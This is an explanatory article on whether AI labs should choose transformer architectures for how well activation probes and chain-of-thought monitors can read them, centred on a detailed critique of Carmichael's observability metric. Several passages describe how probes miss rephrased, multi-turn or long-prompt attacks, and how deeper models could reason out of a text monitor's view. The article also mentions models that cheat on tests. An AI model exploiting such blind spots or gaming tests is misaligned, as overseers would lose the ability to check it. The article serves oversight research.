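# Should AI labs choose model architectures partly for how well the models can be monitored?

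## Model shape, activation monitoring and the argument in outline

Monitorability is how well the people overseeing an AI system can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition follows the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The primer lists actions, outputs and other available evidence as things overseers can examine. For large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the other evidence is mainly the reasoning that many models write out before they answer and the internal numbers, called activations, that every model computes to produce each word.

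A model's shape is the number of layers of computation it has, the width of those layers and the number of parallel parts in each. AI labs choose it before training, mainly for performance and cost. Some researchers now argue that this choice also limits how much a monitor can later learn from the finished model, and that labs should take this into account. The question has become more pressing as labs give models longer tasks with less supervision. AISI tests frontier models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening in those tests, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

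### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce everything the model writes.

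*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes how a language model predicts the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, or list of numbers, and the model starts by looking up the vector for each token in the text. The length of these vectors is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers, which may be 12, 96 or more, is the model's depth. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training repeats this on an enormous amount of text, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers in its matrices) so that the right token would have scored slightly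 higher.

A token's meaning depends on its neighbours, so layers need a way to carry information from one position in the text to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken; change the last word to "wide" and it means the road. Attention heads do the carrying. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *i*, the head compares that token's query with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*:

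weight on *j* = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in the key vector. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A head that had learned to connect pronouns with nouns would put much of its weight on "chicken". Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then sends every position separately through a small feedforward network.

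The heads and the feedforward network add to the vector they start from rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and at any layer it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers, with its number of dimensions acting as something like memory or bandwidth. Small models have hundreds of dimensions and large ones tens of thousands, but demand for the space is still high because a single feedforward network typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and units clear space this way, by adding the negative of existing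 information. The vector at a middle layer can therefore contain intermediate results that are gone by the time the model produces its output.

### Why labs settle the shape first

Training determines the model's weights. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose and training does not change. Depth, width and the number of heads are hyperparameters, and together they form the model's configuration. The remaining choices, such as the data, the length of training and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), make up the training recipe.

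Designers must choose the configuration before training because it sets the dimensions of the matrices that training will fill. The original transformer had a width of 512 and eight heads, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. Each head's query matrix is therefore 512 by 64, or 32,768 weights. With the key, value and output matrices included, the eight heads take about 1 million weights per layer. A feedforward network with 2,048 units adds about 2 million. Doubling the width while keeping the proportions quadruples the total, and none of the old matrices fit the new model. Four heads of length 128 need exactly as many weights as eight of length 64, so two models of the same size can still have different numbers of heads.

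A lab can change the learning rate halfway through a training run, but to change the model's width it usually has to start again, and a frontier run occupies a very large computing cluster for weeks or months. Engineers can partly get around this by cutting layers or heads out of a trained model, or by training a new one to imitate it (distillation). Both take further training and produce a different model, whose properties the lab has to measure again.

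### Probes and activation monitoring

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to detect one property from another model's activations. The model stays frozen throughout. To build a probe for harmful requests, a team collects prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them all through the model and saves the residual-stream vector at some layer, often near the middle. It then fits a second, much smaller set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

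*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

comes out high when the vector *x* belongs to a harmful prompt and low when it does not. For a model of width 4,096, a linear probe like this has 4,097 adjustable numbers, against billions in the model. Activation monitoring is the use of such probes while the model is in service: whenever the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the response, or sends the case on for a closer look.

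Google DeepMind runs probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research that informed them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's probes examine only the user's input, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because a request to find vulnerabilities in one's own code looks much like a request to find them in someone else's. Real attacks are also rare, so the team chose thresholds that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

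The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Checking every request with a second language model can double the bill if the checker is as capable as the model it checks. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of using a language model. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, comparable to the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. When the probe settled the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide enough that the ranking could change.

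The probes do badly on inputs unlike their training data. A plain linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because one harmful passage barely moves an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Scoring ten-token windows and keeping the highest result cut the misses to 3%. But the improved probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as innocent-looking narratives. Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% of the same two sets, so these attacks also evade language-model monitors, though less often.

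### Monitoring written reasoning

The other common practice is to monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering a hard question or taking an action. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads this text and flags signs of misconduct so that the lab can block the action, substitute a safer one or ask a person to look. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this can work. On sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning because the text serves as its working memory, and on easier tasks it often does so anyway. Models that cheat in tests have written lines as plain as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the method as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions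 and outputs alone, but possibly fragile. The text is an incomplete record, however, because harmful reasoning that fits inside the model's activations does not have to appear in it.

### The argument in five premises

Both practices begin with a finished model. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026), an independent researcher, asks the prior question of whether training left anything for a probe to find. Carmichael looked for activation patterns that accompany a model's confident mistakes, which its output gives no warning of, and reports that some models of up to 32 billion weights keep such patterns while others of similar ability lose them. Carmichael concludes that "architecture selection is a monitoring decision" and proposes that labs treat readable activations as a design goal alongside prediction loss and capability. The argument for doing so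 has five premises.

1. Models that perform equally well differ in what a monitor can read from their activations. If they did not, a lab that chose for performance would have settled readability at the same time and would have nothing left to decide.
2. Configuration causes the difference, and does so predictably enough to choose by. A lab picks the shape before it has a model to test. A pattern across finished models is little help if the real cause lies in the data or the learning rate, or if a shape that stays readable under one training recipe loses the signal under another.
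3. What is lost matters for safety. A probe's target may be too narrow for overseers to care about, or they may be able to learn the same thing from the model's output.
4. Labs cannot recover it more cheaply later. The rivals here are better probes, a second model acting as monitor, and extra training that puts the missing signal back.
5. The cost of choosing for it is acceptable. That cost includes any loss of performance or speed, and also the trial runs that a lab would need in order to find out which shapes stay readable.

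The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 33%. A more modest version doesn't need the second premise. As Carmichael points out, a lab could measure how readable its already trained candidates are and take that into account when choosing one to deploy. The lab wouldn't need a theory of which shapes work, but it would need more than one finished model to choose from. The fifth premise determines how much a lab would have to give up. Monitorability need only break ties between equally good designs if readable shapes perform as well as others. Otherwise, the lab has to decide how much performance it would sacrifice.

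Depth is a second reason for the same conclusion, because it affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. While a transformer computes a single token, information moves only upward through the layers. Korbak and colleagues observe that a result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes a token and reads it back as input. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row the model can compute without writing anything. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants labs to report this limit, which it calls "opaque serial depth". Adding layers, or passing activations through the same layers several times, allows more reasoning that is never written down for a text monitor to check. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning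 without written steps. Korbak and colleagues had already suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose chain of thought nobody can monitor, and that they document the decision if they deploy the model.

This second route does not depend on Carmichael's measurements, because it derives the link between shape and monitoring from how information flows through a transformer. It still requires showing that the hidden reasoning matters, that no easier remedy exists and that the sacrifice is tolerable. The two routes may also favour different designs. Carmichael treats them as independent. A model could write legible reasoning but have lost its activation signal, or the reverse, so a lab that relied on both kinds of monitor would have to check each shape separately for each kind.

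## What observability means and how it is measured

Most of the evidence for the first premise depends on a single score, called observability. *Architectural Observability Collapse in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a version of the paper introduced above, defines it as how well a linear probe on one layer predicts a model's loss on each token, beyond what can be predicted from the model's confidence and the size of its activations.

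Ordinary probing leaves out the last part of that definition. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of only 30%, anyone with access to the output can see that it is uncertain without using a probe. A probe that only detects this uncertainty adds nothing to a monitor, however accurate it looks. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) includes "control tasks" in the standard framework, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and check that the real probe does better. As Carmichael points out, a probe can pass that test and still be redundant with the model's own confidence.

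### From loss to a label

Carmichael runs a frozen model over WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and records three numbers at every token. One is the loss:

ℓ = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

This is about 0.1 if the model assigned that token a probability of 90%, and 3.9 if it assigned 2%. Another is the top probability *p*, the highest the model assigned to any token, which serves as the measure of confidence. The last is the activation norm ‖*x*‖, the length of the residual-stream vector *x* at the layer under study. Carmichael includes it because a probe could respond to the vector's length without detecting anything specific to errors.

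A least-squares regression then predicts the loss from the other two numbers:

predicted ℓ = *a* + *b*₁*p* + *b*₂‖*x*‖

The residual, ε = ℓ − predicted ℓ, is the part of the loss that confidence and norm do not predict. A token gets the label 1 if its residual is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the four models whose coefficients Carmichael compares, *b*₁ is close to −5. To illustrate, suppose we ignore the norm and the predicted loss is 4.9 − 5*p*. If the model is 90% sure of a token but wrong, and gave the true token only 2%, the regression predicts a loss of 0.4. The actual loss is 3.9, so the label is 1. At another token, the top probability is 20% and the true token had 5%. The loss is high, at 3.0, but it is below the predicted 3.9, so the label is 0. The labels therefore mark tokens on which the model did worse than its confidence implied, which are not always the tokens it got wrong.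 Carmichael calls this property "decision quality" and says the term refers only to the residual loss, not to whether the model's reasoning is correct.

### From the label to ρ_partial

Carmichael then trains a linear probe, with score *s* as before, to predict these labels. Training takes about 270,000 tokens for the smallest GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights and a width of 768), or 350 tokens per dimension of *x*. Carmichael repeats this for the model's other layers, keeps the layer with the best score, and reports the mean of seven probes that start from different random weights. The best layer in this GPT-2 is the eighth of twelve.

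The score compares *s* with the loss itself on text that the probe has not seen. Carmichael first replaces every quantity by its rank, so that a few enormous losses do not dominate. Separate regressions then remove from the ranks of *s*, and from the ranks of ℓ, whatever the two controls can account for, and the score is the correlation between what remains:

ρ_partial = corr(residual of *s* given *p* and ‖*x*‖, residual of ℓ given *p* and ‖*x*‖)

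With only one control, say the top probability, the calculation reduces to a formula that fits on a line:

ρ_partial = (ρ(*s*,ℓ) − ρ(*s*,*p*) · ρ(ℓ,*p*)) / √((1 − ρ(*s*,*p*)²)(1 − ρ(ℓ,*p*)²))

In an illustrative case, the correlation is 0.51 between probe score and loss, −0.5 between probe score and confidence, and −0.6 between loss and confidence. If probe score and loss were related only through confidence, their correlation would be (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 0.30. Subtracting this from 0.51 leaves 0.21. Dividing by √(0.75 × 0.64), or about 0.69, gives an observability score of about 0.30.

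The real figures for the smallest GPT-2 are close to these. Its raw correlation of 0.514 falls to 0.289 under the two standard controls. Carmichael also tried others:

| Control | Explanation it tests | GPT-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.514 |
| Top probability | The probe only detects low confidence | 0.289 |
| Top probability and norm | The probe also responds to the size of the activations | 0.289 |
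| A small neural network given the same two numbers | Confidence predicts loss along a curve that the standard control misses | 0.319 |
| Top probability, norm and logit entropy | The probe detects how the model spreads its remaining probability | 0.211 |
| Top probability, norm and a final-layer predictor (r_OC) | The end of the model contains the same information | 0.099 or 0.140, depending on the run |

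The standard controls reduce the probe score less for GPT-2 than for most models. Carmichael's published code computes the reduction as (raw − controlled) / raw, which is 43.8% for GPT-2. Across 14 models from six families, the average is 60.3% and the highest is 75.8%. A raw probe score therefore typically overstates what a monitor would gain from the activations by a factor of two to three. These percentages are shares of a correlation, so the average does not mean that output confidence would reveal 60% of the errors.

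Of the controls, logit entropy changes the results most. It measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens. Two outputs can both give their top token 40%, but entropy is lower when a second token also has 40% than when the remaining 60% is spread over thousands of tokens. A monitor could compute entropy from the output without access to the activations, yet the standard score does not control for it. Controlling for it removes another 27% of GPT-2's score. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model that Carmichael counts as healthy, it cuts the score from 0.240 to 0.103. A high ρ_partial thus shows that the activations add information beyond the top probability, but a monitor that read the whole output distribution would already have part of that information.

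### Controlling for the final layer

Carmichael's second score, r_OC, is meant to deal with this. A small neural network with 64 hidden units learns to predict the loss from the activations of the model's final layer, and its prediction joins the other two controls:

r_OC = corr(residual of *s*, residual of ℓ), both given *p*, ‖*x*‖ and the final-layer prediction

A positive r_OC is evidence that later layers have removed information from the residual stream, because the probe extracted information about errors from a middle layer and the network could not recover it from the last layer.

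The score r_OC is positive for all four sizes of GPT-2, but its exact value is unstable. For the smallest model, Carmichael gives 0.099 in the main text and 0.140 in an appendix that uses more probe seeds. For the largest model, the values are 0.174 and 0.084. Carmichael describes r_OC as growing with model size in the main text but reports no steady trend in the appendix. Small differences in r_OC between models are therefore weak evidence.

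The control may also be too weak. Carmichael enlarged the network from 64 to 512 hidden units on Qwen 2.5 7B and got the same r_OC of about 0.13, so the network's size is not the limit. But adding logit entropy to the standard controls left only 0.103 for that model. Entropy is fully determined by the final layer, so a network that had extracted everything relevant from that layer should not leave noticeably more than the entropy control does. A better predictor could probably recover from the output some of what r_OC counts as missing.

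Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested a much stronger output-side control. They gave two chat models cybersecurity questions and built a classifier that predicts errors from the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then used AUROC to measure how much adding the models' activations improved the predictions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

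On one task the models had to recall the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.944 by itself, but the output classifier already scored 0.989, and adding the probe raised this by less than 0.002. On multiple-choice questions, where the output revealed less, the activations added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the classifier could read the model's full response instead of only the option it chose. All these gains exceeded their margins of error. Li and colleagues' results support Carmichael's view that activations contain information beyond the output, and they also show that the amount depends heavily on how thoroughly the comparison uses the output.

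### Checks for circularity

Carmichael's procedure controls for confidence twice, once to make the labels and again to compute the score. This could make the measurement circular. The probe might learn a quirk of the regression that produced its labels, and that quirk could raise its score because the score uses the same controls.

If the procedure itself created the scores in this way, it should also produce them with meaningless labels. Carmichael shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the tokens, and probes on GPT-2 then averaged 0.014, against 0.292 with the real labels. Simple statistics of the activations, such as the norm or the share of active units, scored between −0.11 and zero on the same target, so a probe cannot reach 0.29 by detecting these alone.

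Untrained probes with random weights should also score near zero, and in most models they do. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, however, an untrained probe scored 0.213, higher than the trained probes of some models that Carmichael counts as healthy. Carmichael attributes this to the geometry of that model's activations. A new model's score therefore means little without a random baseline from the same model.

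Carmichael tested whether the result depends on the probe's random starting weights by training 20 probes with different ones on layer 11 of GPT-2. They scored between 0.279 and 0.284 and ranked the tokens almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.993. This narrow range reflects only differences in starting weights, since all 20 probes used the same activations and text. When Carmichael resampled the documents for Qwen 2.5 7B, the 95% interval ran from 0.215 to 0.270.

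The most direct check for circularity used a separate residualiser split. Carmichael fitted the regression on one set of documents, then trained and scored the probes on others, so that quirks of the fit could not inflate the probes' scores. GPT-2's score stayed at 0.288. Three other models also kept their classification, including two classified as collapsed, and no score changed by more than 0.017 in a like-for-like comparison.

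These results make it unlikely that the labelling produces the signal, but they are less reassuring about other kinds of text. When Carmichael trained probes on C4, a large collection of web pages, six of the seven models tested scored close to zero, including several that do well on Wikipedia. Carmichael counts this in the measure's favour, because it shows that the target does not create a signal in every text. It also shows that the measure depends on clean training text. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept between 45% and 75% of their score when Carmichael tested them on C4. On GPT-2, the Wikipedia probe scored 0.539 on Python code but only 0.086 on another collection of web text. Carmichael suggests that the probe partly detects how hard the structure of a text is to predict, as when code needs a closing bracket. The 0.289 therefore applies to GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and a monitor for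 another setting would need its own measurement.

### Where the thresholds come from

Carmichael treats a ρ_partial of 0.15 or less as the detection floor, because shuffled, random and undertrained probes mostly score near or below it. Scores from about 0.21 upwards count as healthy, and scores in between are indeterminate. A model has undergone observability collapse if no layer scores above the floor and r_OC is close to zero. The threshold for healthy scores comes from Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained in nearly the same way at several sizes. The lowest score among the Pythia models that did not collapse was 0.208.

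Both thresholds come from the same experiments they are used to interpret. The healthy Pythia models therefore all lie above the healthy threshold by construction, and the gap between the two groups only describes this set of models. To test whether it predicts anything about other models, someone would have to fix the thresholds first and then measure models that weren't used to set them. Carmichael also gives no number for "close to zero", even though one collapsed model has an r_OC of 0.043, not far below the lowest healthy value of 0.059.

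The floor also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. With 150 to 450 training tokens per dimension, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model scored between 0.145 and 0.153, which is at the floor. Its score rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per dimension and 0.248 at 1,000. At Carmichael's usual 350, this model would have looked collapsed or nearly so, and the error bars would not have revealed the problem because the low scores were so close together. Carmichael reports that the collapsed models stay collapsed at token counts well above the range where this problem appeared. Even so, anyone who gets a low score should first check whether it rises with more training tokens.

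### Information the model itself uses

A probe can find information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties they did not need for the task. In synthetic tests, models even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

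Establishing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six Pythia models at eight points in training, for target variables in four families of simple tasks. The probes could read the variable almost perfectly at every model size from the earliest of these points. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's own direction and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of pushes of the same size in random directions. The effects did not differ detectably in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. The models may still use the information in a way this test missed, because the intervention was deliberately weak, acting at one layer and along one direction.

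*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It breaks a true/false probe into many smaller features and finds that the features most closely aligned with the probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers. Selecting features by both alignment and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting them by alignment alone.

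A monitor can use information that the model does not use, as long as that information reliably accompanies the model's errors. But training can remove such information without making the model's predictions worse, which may be how a model improves while its observability falls.

In Pythia 410M, one of Xun's six models, Xun's probe reads its target variable almost perfectly, while Carmichael's error signal is almost absent. The same activations can therefore make one target easy to read and another nearly unreadable, so a collapse in Carmichael's sense is the loss of one particular signal. Carmichael suggests applying the protocol to factuality, appropriate refusals and deception, and leaves open whether those signals would disappear in the same models.

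### Understanding how the model works

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a model compute what, and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Observability does not require that understanding. A probe needs only activations and labels, and its score does not show why the two are related.

In GPT-2, Carmichael's probe direction is almost at right angles to the direction in which the activations vary most, and the ten largest directions of variation together account for only 3.7% of the probe direction. Carmichael also tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of features, many of which people can interpret. A probe on its 24,576 features scored 0.255, against 0.290 for a probe on the raw activations. The features are easier to understand than the raw activations but were slightly worse for monitoring, probably because the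 autoencoder learns to reproduce the large variations and loses some of the small ones.

Understanding does not guarantee observability either. Researchers might trace exactly how a collapsed model copies a name from one sentence to the next and still have no single reading that indicates when the model is confidently wrong. They could try to build a monitor from their knowledge of the mechanism, but Carmichael's score assesses a different kind of monitor.

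### Readable written reasoning

Carmichael describes the readability of activations and of the chain of thought as independent but did not test this. Half of the claim is easy to accept, namely that activations can be readable without a chain of thought. GPT-2 writes no reasoning when it predicts the next word of a Wikipedia article, but its activations still contain the error signal.

The other half calls for a model with readable reasoning and unreadable activations. The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B is such a model is mixed. Its instruction-tuned version writes out its steps when asked, and Carmichael scores its base version as collapsed, at 0.093. But Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, got useful information from the activations of the instruction-tuned version. Wang had it and two other models answer numerical questions about company filings with step-by-step reasoning, then posed each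 question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. On the confident answers, a linear probe on Llama's activations beat the best output signal by 0.151 AUROC, as large a lead as for either of the other models. Li and colleagues also gained more from Llama's activations than from those of Qwen 2.5 7B, the reverse of Carmichael's ranking.

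The candidate therefore fails, at least for this kind of error. Instruction tuning may have changed the model, though it made little difference to the score in most of the models Carmichael checked. A likelier reason is that the probes were trained for different tasks. Wang's learned to recognise wrong answers to one type of question from activations averaged over the whole response, while Carmichael's predicted the loss on single tokens of Wikipedia text. Part of Wang's result may also come from recognising difficult questions, since a probe on an untrained network with random weights still reached 0.625.

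Wang's experiment does not show whether a chain-of-thought monitor would have done as well as the probe, because no separate checker read the reasoning. The probe's lead was greatest for sign errors and for cases where the model took the right figures from the filing but applied the wrong operation. Someone reading the written steps could plausibly spot such mistakes. If so, the two monitors would overlap more than Carmichael's claim of independence suggests.

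## Whether equally capable models differ, and whether configuration is the cause

The main evidence that equally capable models differ in readability, and that configuration is the cause, comes from the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained for controlled comparisons. All of them learned from about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English documents. They share a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), a type of optimiser and a general form of learning-rate schedule. Commercial developers may change any of these between model sizes, so differences between Pythia models are easier to attribute to size and shape.

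### The Pythia scores

Carmichael measured nine finished Pythia models. The one marked "deduplicated" matches the standard 1.4B model, except that EleutherAI trained it on a copy of the Pile without repeated documents.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | ρ_partial | r_OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
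| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, while the six others score between 0.21 and 0.38. The number of weights doesn't explain this gap, because the low-scoring models come in two sizes, and the 1B model falls between them but scores in the higher range. Width doesn't explain it either, because the 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide, but only the 1.4B model scores low.

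The low scores do not come from a poor choice of layer, because every layer in the collapsed models stays near 0.10, whereas the healthy models have a clear peak in the middle or later layers. The controls for confidence did not create the low scores either, since the probe's correlation with loss in Pythia 410M is only 0.175 before any controls, compared with 0.514 for the smallest GPT-2. When Carmichael trained ten probes on shuffled labels from the 1.4B model, their scores averaged −0.002 and none exceeded 0.051, so 0.106 is weak but more than noise.

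### How the signal changes during training

EleutherAI saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Carmichael took ten from the 1B model and ten from the 1.4B model, then rebuilt the labels and trained new probes for each checkpoint.

| Training step | 1B perplexity | 1B ρ_partial | 1.4B perplexity | 1.4B ρ_partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,424.9 | 0.315 | 1,660.9 | 0.297 |
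| 1,000 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 136.3 | 0.314 |
| 2,000 | 62.6 | 0.288 | 61.8 | 0.231 |
| 4,000 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 40.3 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 32.3 | 0.242 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

Both models start out readable, and both fall below the detection floor of 0.15 around step 16,000. The 1B model recovers by step 32,000. The 1.4B model stays low, returns briefly to the healthy range at step 64,000, and then collapses again, even though its perplexity improves throughout. In the 1.4B model, the part of the signal that the final layer does not reveal (r_OC) shrinks most, from 36% of ρ_partial at step 1,000 to 3% at the end, while in the 1B model it rises from 33% to 49%.

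Carmichael concludes that a model with 24 layers and 16 heads can represent the signal, but that training then erases it. But the early and late scores may not measure the same thing. At step 256, both models have a perplexity above 1,400 and can barely predict text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that language models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is. A probe could then score well by recognising contexts in which a rare word is likely to follow. As the model learns to use such cues itself, they would affect its confidence, and the controls would remove them from the score. If so, the 1.4B model may never have had the kind of signal that the finished 1B model has. Carmichael did not test whether a probe trained on an early checkpoint still works on a later one, which would help distinguish these explanations.

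Whether a shape counts as healthy also depends on when training stops. At step 16,000 both models are below the floor, and at step 64,000 both count as healthy. At step 128,000 the 1B model scores 0.206, just under the lowest healthy score in the finished suite. Pythia's schedule lowers the learning rate gradually until the end of training, so a run planned to end at step 64,000 might have scored differently from a checkpoint taken at that step. Still, the 1.4B model's score fell by 0.108 between step 64,000 and the end of training, slightly more than the 0.102 gap between the best collapsed model in the suite and the worst healthy one.

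### Whether the two models perform equally well

Carmichael describes the final perplexities of the 1B and 1.4B models, 20.6 and 18.4, as comparable. Since perplexity is the exponential of average loss, the difference in loss is

ln(20.6 / 18.4) ≈ 0.11 nats per token

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The collapsed model is the better predictor of the two. It also has about 40% more weights, because the models match in width but not in depth. The documentation for Carmichael's code states that preserving the signal "is not a capability tax". This pair cannot establish that, because the readable model performs worse.

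The checkpoints allow a fairer comparison, since the 1.4B model reached each of the 1B model's later perplexities at an earlier step.

| Perplexity | 1B ρ_partial (step) | 1.4B ρ_partial (step) |
|---|---|---|
| About 41 | 0.226 (4,000) | 0.254 (4,000) |
| About 25 | 0.252 (32,000) | 0.123 (16,000) |
| About 23 | 0.257 (64,000) | 0.113 (32,000) |
| 20.6 | 0.246 (143,000) | 0.214 (64,000) |

At perplexities of about 25 and 23, the 1B model scores more than twice as high as the 1.4B model, so two equally good predictors differ in what a probe can read, as the argument requires. But at 20.6, the 1B model's final perplexity, the difference shrinks to 0.032 and both models have healthy scores. The 1B checkpoint at step 128,000 has almost the same perplexity, 20.4, and scores slightly lower than the 1.4B model at step 64,000.

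Better prediction doesn't seem to remove the signal in general, since the larger Pythia models should predict better than the 1.4B model and still score between 0.208 and 0.240. It is harder to rule out that some models lose the signal as they improve and others don't, for reasons that have little to do with their configuration. The 1.4B model's final collapse comes at a lower perplexity than the 1B model ever reaches, so better prediction could have caused it.

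Perplexity is also a narrow measure of capability. A lab choosing between two designs would compare them on coding, mathematics and other tasks, where models with equal perplexity can differ. Carmichael does not report such a comparison for the Pythia pair.

### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

The same pattern of healthy and collapsed models appears in other families, although their developers did not train them for controlled comparisons. Carmichael applied the same protocol to five Qwen 2.5 models, three Llama models and one Mistral model.

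| Model | Layers | Heads | ρ_partial | r_OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 14 | 0.215 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 28 | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 40 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
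| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B are about the same size, but Qwen's score is 2.9 times as high as Llama's. The seven Qwen probes scored between 0.225 and 0.288 and the seven Llama probes between 0.084 and 0.102, so the choice of probe cannot explain the gap. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also have very different scores, 0.313 and 0.093, even though they have the same depth, width and number of heads.

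None of these pairs is matched on measured capability. The 3B models are matched in size, and the Mistral and Llama models in broad shape. Their perplexities would also be hard to compare, because each family splits text into tokens differently, and predicting a long token is a different task from predicting a short one. The observability scores have the same problem, because each probe predicts the loss on its own family's tokens. This difference in tokens is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in scores, but it makes small differences between families hard to interpret.

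The Llama models also differ in how they were trained. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions by cutting down and distilling larger models, and trained the 8B version in the ordinary way. Carmichael lists Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher for the 1B model. If so, a model with a healthy score learned from the outputs of one that had collapsed, and the drop from 0.286 to 0.091 between the 1B and 3B models could come from the distillation as easily as from the change of shape.

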